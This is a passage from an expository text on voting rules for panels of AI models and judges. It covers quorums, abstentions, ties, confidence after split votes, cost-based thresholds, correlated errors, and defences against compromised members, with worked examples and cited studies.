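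A *quorum* is the minimum number of members that must be present, or must vote, for the result to count. According to *Liquid Democracy* (2016), practical rules often combine a minimum turnout with a minimum share of the votes cast. Under such a rule, a member can cause a proposal to pass by voting against it. Suppose the quorum is three votes and two members vote in favor. If a third member votes against, the proposal passes 2–1, but if that member abstains, the vote is 2–0 and the proposal fails for lack of a quorum. Requiring a minimum number of votes for the winning answer avoids this problem.

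Abstentions also make ties possible in a committee with an odd number of members. The program can then flip a coin, ask more members, give no decision or use a default answer. A default makes one answer harder to overturn than the other. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) shows that if six judges vote and a tie means rejection, changing one vote can overturn a 4–2 approval but not a 4–2 rejection. The default should therefore be the answer that does less harm if it is wrong.

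If everyone abstains, Flater's rules give no decision. A default answer can be better than no decision when it is much more likely beforehand, as in the earlier group of seven with a 90% prior, but the program should record that no votes support it.

Sometimes a vote is missing only because it is late. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) studied when to stop waiting if the aim is to follow the majority's preference. They assume that every possible number of supporters is equally likely beforehand. If three members of a five-member committee have voted 2–1 in favour, the chance that most of the five are in favour is 80%. In a very large electorate, the same 2–1 vote gives only a 69% chance of majority support. The best rule therefore depends on the lead, the turnout and the time left. In tests on past referendums of Polkadot, a blockchain network,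 a version with a 2% error tolerance had a median decision time of 11 days, compared with the full 28. Its decisions differed from the result at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases.

One reason for a quorum is that absent members may have preferences that would change the result. That reason doesn't apply to a model that abstains because it doesn't know the answer.

### The meaning of a split vote

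Sasahara and colleagues calculated how likely the majority is to be right once the votes are known. If members are independent and each has competence p, the probability depends only on the lead d:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

With 14 members at 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average. After an 8–6 vote, the lead is two, and the probability falls to

1 / (1 + (3/7)²) = 0.845.

A 2–0 vote with 12 abstentions would be equally strong evidence, provided that the members that vote still have a competence of 0.7.

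Splits are normal, though users may think they mean the panel has failed. In this panel, at least two members are on each side 95% of the time. For any competence below 0.8, such splits become more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens with six members at a competence of 0.6 and with 14 at 0.7. A system should therefore show users how likely the answer is to be right given the actual vote, not just which side won. Sasahara and colleagues add that a minority's warning of a serious risk should stay visible.

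The 84.5% figure is too high if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose members' competence is 0.89 on half the questions and 0.51 on the rest, which still averages 0.7. The majority in an 8–6 vote is then right only 52% of the time, because nearly all votes that close occur on the hard questions. Designers should therefore use labelled questions to measure how often the majority is right at each vote split.

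Shu had seven models judge 3,241 pieces of code. The majority was right 82.4% of the time overall but 62.1% of the time when the vote was 4–3. These close votes made up 16% of the total, and letting a partial software test decide them raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. A designer can therefore send close votes for an extra check instead of leaving them undecided. In this case, though, the best judge alone was more accurate (87.2%), as was the test alone (87.6%), and close votes accounted for only 199 of the panel's 569 errors.

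### When false approvals cost more

Suppose a false approval costs c_A and a false rejection costs c_R. The committee should approve an item if

P(good given the votes) × c_R > P(bad given the votes) × c_A.

If good and bad items are equally common and members recognise both equally well, a lead of d votes for approval gives odds of (p/(1 − p))^d that the item is good. The lead must therefore satisfy

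d > log(c_A/c_R) / log(p/(1 − p)).

For independent members with a competence of 0.7, this gives:

| Cost of a false approval, relative to a false rejection | Lead needed | Result needed if all five members vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3–2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4–1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4–1 |
| 20 | 4 | 5–0 |
| 100 | 6 | Approval is impossible |

If bad items are twice as common as good ones, the designer doubles the cost ratio. The 2–1 vote in the opening example justifies approval only if the ratio is below 2.3, while a 2–0 vote would justify it at any ratio below 5.4. A percentage threshold handles abstentions badly because it treats 2–1 and 20–10 alike, although the first is a lead of one vote and the second a lead of ten. Correlated errors weaken the evidence from a large lead. In Li and Hai's committees, accounting for them changed the best threshold in 41% of cases.

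The formula also needs adjusting when members approve too easily, like the lenient judge described earlier. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 students' programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. At those rates, a model is about six times as likely to reject invalid feedback as valid feedback, so a few rejections should outweigh many acceptances.

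Jain and colleagues found that rejecting feedback when just four judges voted it invalid worked best. This rule caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. They needed labelled feedback to find this threshold, and a different set of judges would probably need a different one.

Missing votes affected the rules differently. When all 14 models vote, blocking an item with four rejections is equivalent to requiring 11 acceptances. But if ten models accept, one rejects and three votes are missing, the item passes the four-rejection rule and fails the 11-acceptance rule. In the original data, 9.7% of votes were missing, and requiring eight acceptances misjudged one model's share of valid feedback by 14.8 percentage points. After repairs reduced the missing votes to 3.5%, that rule's largest error was 4.8 points. Missing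 votes had little effect on the four-rejection rule, whose largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points.

### Fewer errors but fewer answers

If a committee can decline to answer, a stricter voting threshold reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied this tradeoff by sampling one model repeatedly. An answer wins if it gets at least k votes and more than any other answer; otherwise, the group abstains. The paper calls a low k permissive and a high k restrictive.

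In their model, each sample gives the right answer, one tempting wrong answer, or one of many scattered wrong answers that never win. Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. Five independent samples then give these results:

| Votes needed | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 9.2% | 10.6% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 5.8% | 26.0% | 92.2% |
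| 4 | 33.7% | 0.7% | 65.6% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | under 0.1% | 92.2% | 99.6% |

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues proved that raising the threshold never increases the share of questions answered or the share answered correctly. They also proved that with the lowest threshold, a very large group is almost always right if the right answer is more common than the tempting wrong one, and almost always wrong if it is less common. Scattered answers affect only how many samples this takes.

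A strict threshold makes the group's answers less reliable on questions where members are more likely to give the tempting wrong answer than the right one. If the probabilities of those two answers in the example were swapped, a unanimous group would be right only 0.4% of the time. A strict threshold therefore makes the answers that meet it more reliable overall only if such questions are rare enough.

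With 50 samples from Llama 3 70B, the strictest voting thresholds raised accuracy on answered multiplication problems from 61% to 88%. When Llama 3 8B extracted three facts from 500 heart-surgery reports, accuracy on answered questions rose from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity, from 85% to 94% for the narrowing of a valve, and from 70% to 93% for leakage through it. Voting with a permissive threshold improved on a single answer by at most four points. These models are old, but the trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions answered doesn't depend on their age.

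The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. For the four-model panel on OlympiadBench described earlier, requiring three models to agree cut right answers by 9.6 points and wrong ones by 18.6, which is worthwhile if the harm is more than about half the benefit. Requiring all four to agree cut right answers by another 14.4 points but wrong ones by only 4.0, so the harm would have to be at least 3.6 times the benefit to justify the stricter rule.

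### When unanimity is misleading

No threshold can catch an error that every member makes. All 14 of Jain and colleagues' judges accepted the same 26% of invalid feedback, so it would have passed even if any single judge could veto it. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 questions. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, 14 members with a competence of 0.7 and a latent correlation of 0.5 were all wrong on about one question in 66, whereas independent members would all be wrong on one in 20 million.

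A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter. Suppose that on 99% of questions, each of nine members has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, but on the other 1% a shared misconception leads them all to the same wrong answer. An 8–1 majority is then right 99.7% of the time, but a unanimous vote is right only 80% of the time. The members all agree on the right answer on only about 4% of questions, so the shared misconception accounts for a fifth of unanimous votes.

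*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. In its example, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and there is a 1% chance that the line-up is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the chance of guilt is 94%, but if ten do, it is only 59%, because ten witnesses would rarely all agree in an unbiased line-up. The chance never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

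Unanimity can still be a good sign in real panels of models. Kohli's judges were right far more often when they all agreed. A designer should measure how often the actual panel is right when it is unanimous, instead of multiplying the members' error rates.

### Low turnout and compromised members

Abstention gives more influence to the remaining voters, including any that are confidently wrong, biased or compromised. If the other members favour the right answer by a margin of d votes, d votes for the wrong answer force a tie, and d + 1 votes make the wrong answer win.

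Suppose a committee has 20 honest members who each vote correctly with probability 0.7. If they all vote, a typical result is 14–6, so saboteurs need nine votes to win. If only five honest members vote and split 4–1, saboteurs need four. If all 20 abstain, saboteurs need only one. In a debate, members' willingness to compromise may dilute a saboteur's influence, as Pappu and colleagues suggested, but in an ordinary vote count a saboteur's ballot has full weight.

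The risk can outweigh the benefit of abstaining. In the earlier group of seven, each member has a 1/4 chance of knowing the answer, and a coin flip settles ties. The table shows the group's accuracy when some of the seven always vote for the wrong answer.

| Compromised members | Uninformed members abstain | Uninformed members guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 38.1% |

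With one compromised member, abstention is still better, but its advantage shrinks from almost 18 points to five. With two, it is better for uninformed members to guess, because their guesses make it less likely that the two fixed votes decide the result. The compromised members here are always wrong. A merely overconfident member would do less damage but would be harder to notice.

### Protections and their costs

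A designer can require a minimum number of votes for the winning answer. The next table shows the effect in the same group if uninformed members abstain and the group makes no decision when there is a tie or nobody votes. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered.

| Votes the winning answer needs | No compromised members | One compromised member |
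|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 / 0 / 13.3 | 46.6 / 17.8 / 35.6 |
| 2 | 55.5 / 0 / 44.5 | 46.6 / 0 / 53.4 |
| 4 (a majority of all seven) | 7.1 / 0 / 92.9 | 3.8 / 0 / 96.2 |

Requiring two votes removes every error that one compromised member could cause. But if no member is compromised, the group's rate of right answers falls by 31 points with no benefit. Requiring a majority of all seven members makes the group almost useless, because four of them rarely know the answer.

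Against one compromised member, a quorum of two votes cast works as well as requiring a minimum number of votes for the winning answer. Against two, the quorum would have to be four, because the compromised members' own votes count towards it, whereas requiring three votes for the winning answer is enough. If no member is compromised, the group answers 7.1% of questions with the four-vote quorum and 24.4% when the winning answer needs three votes.

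Strict thresholds also make it easier to block decisions. In an example from *Safe Voting* (2020), three honest voters and two fake identities vote on a proposal that needs more than 90% support. The fake voters need all three honest votes to pass it, but they can block it by voting against it. It would take 19 honest votes to overcome their two. A rule that lets a few members veto an approval has the same weakness. Strict thresholds are therefore safest when keeping the status quo does little harm.

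*Capping the votes from one source* helps when compromised members are copies of each other. If the two compromised members in the group of seven share one vote, accuracy rises from 23.5% to 56.5%. A cap can also lower accuracy, depending on how good the source is. In the earlier example of two confident members who share a 90%-accurate source, limiting them to one vote lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 84.7%. A cap does nothing against members that share a bias but appear to come from different sources.

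If the designer knows about a bias but can't remove it, uninformed members can vote to offset it, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's elections with partisans. When two extra votes always went to A, offsetting them with votes for B raised the seven-voter group's accuracy from 70.0% to 85.2%. But if the two biased votes disappear and the uninformed members keep voting for B at the same rate, the group is right 99.7% of the time when the answer is B and only 47.1% when it is A. Its overall accuracy is then 73.4%, compared with 93.3% if they abstain. The designer has to check regularly that the bias still exists, for example by comparing how often each member votes for A with how often A is right on labelled questions.
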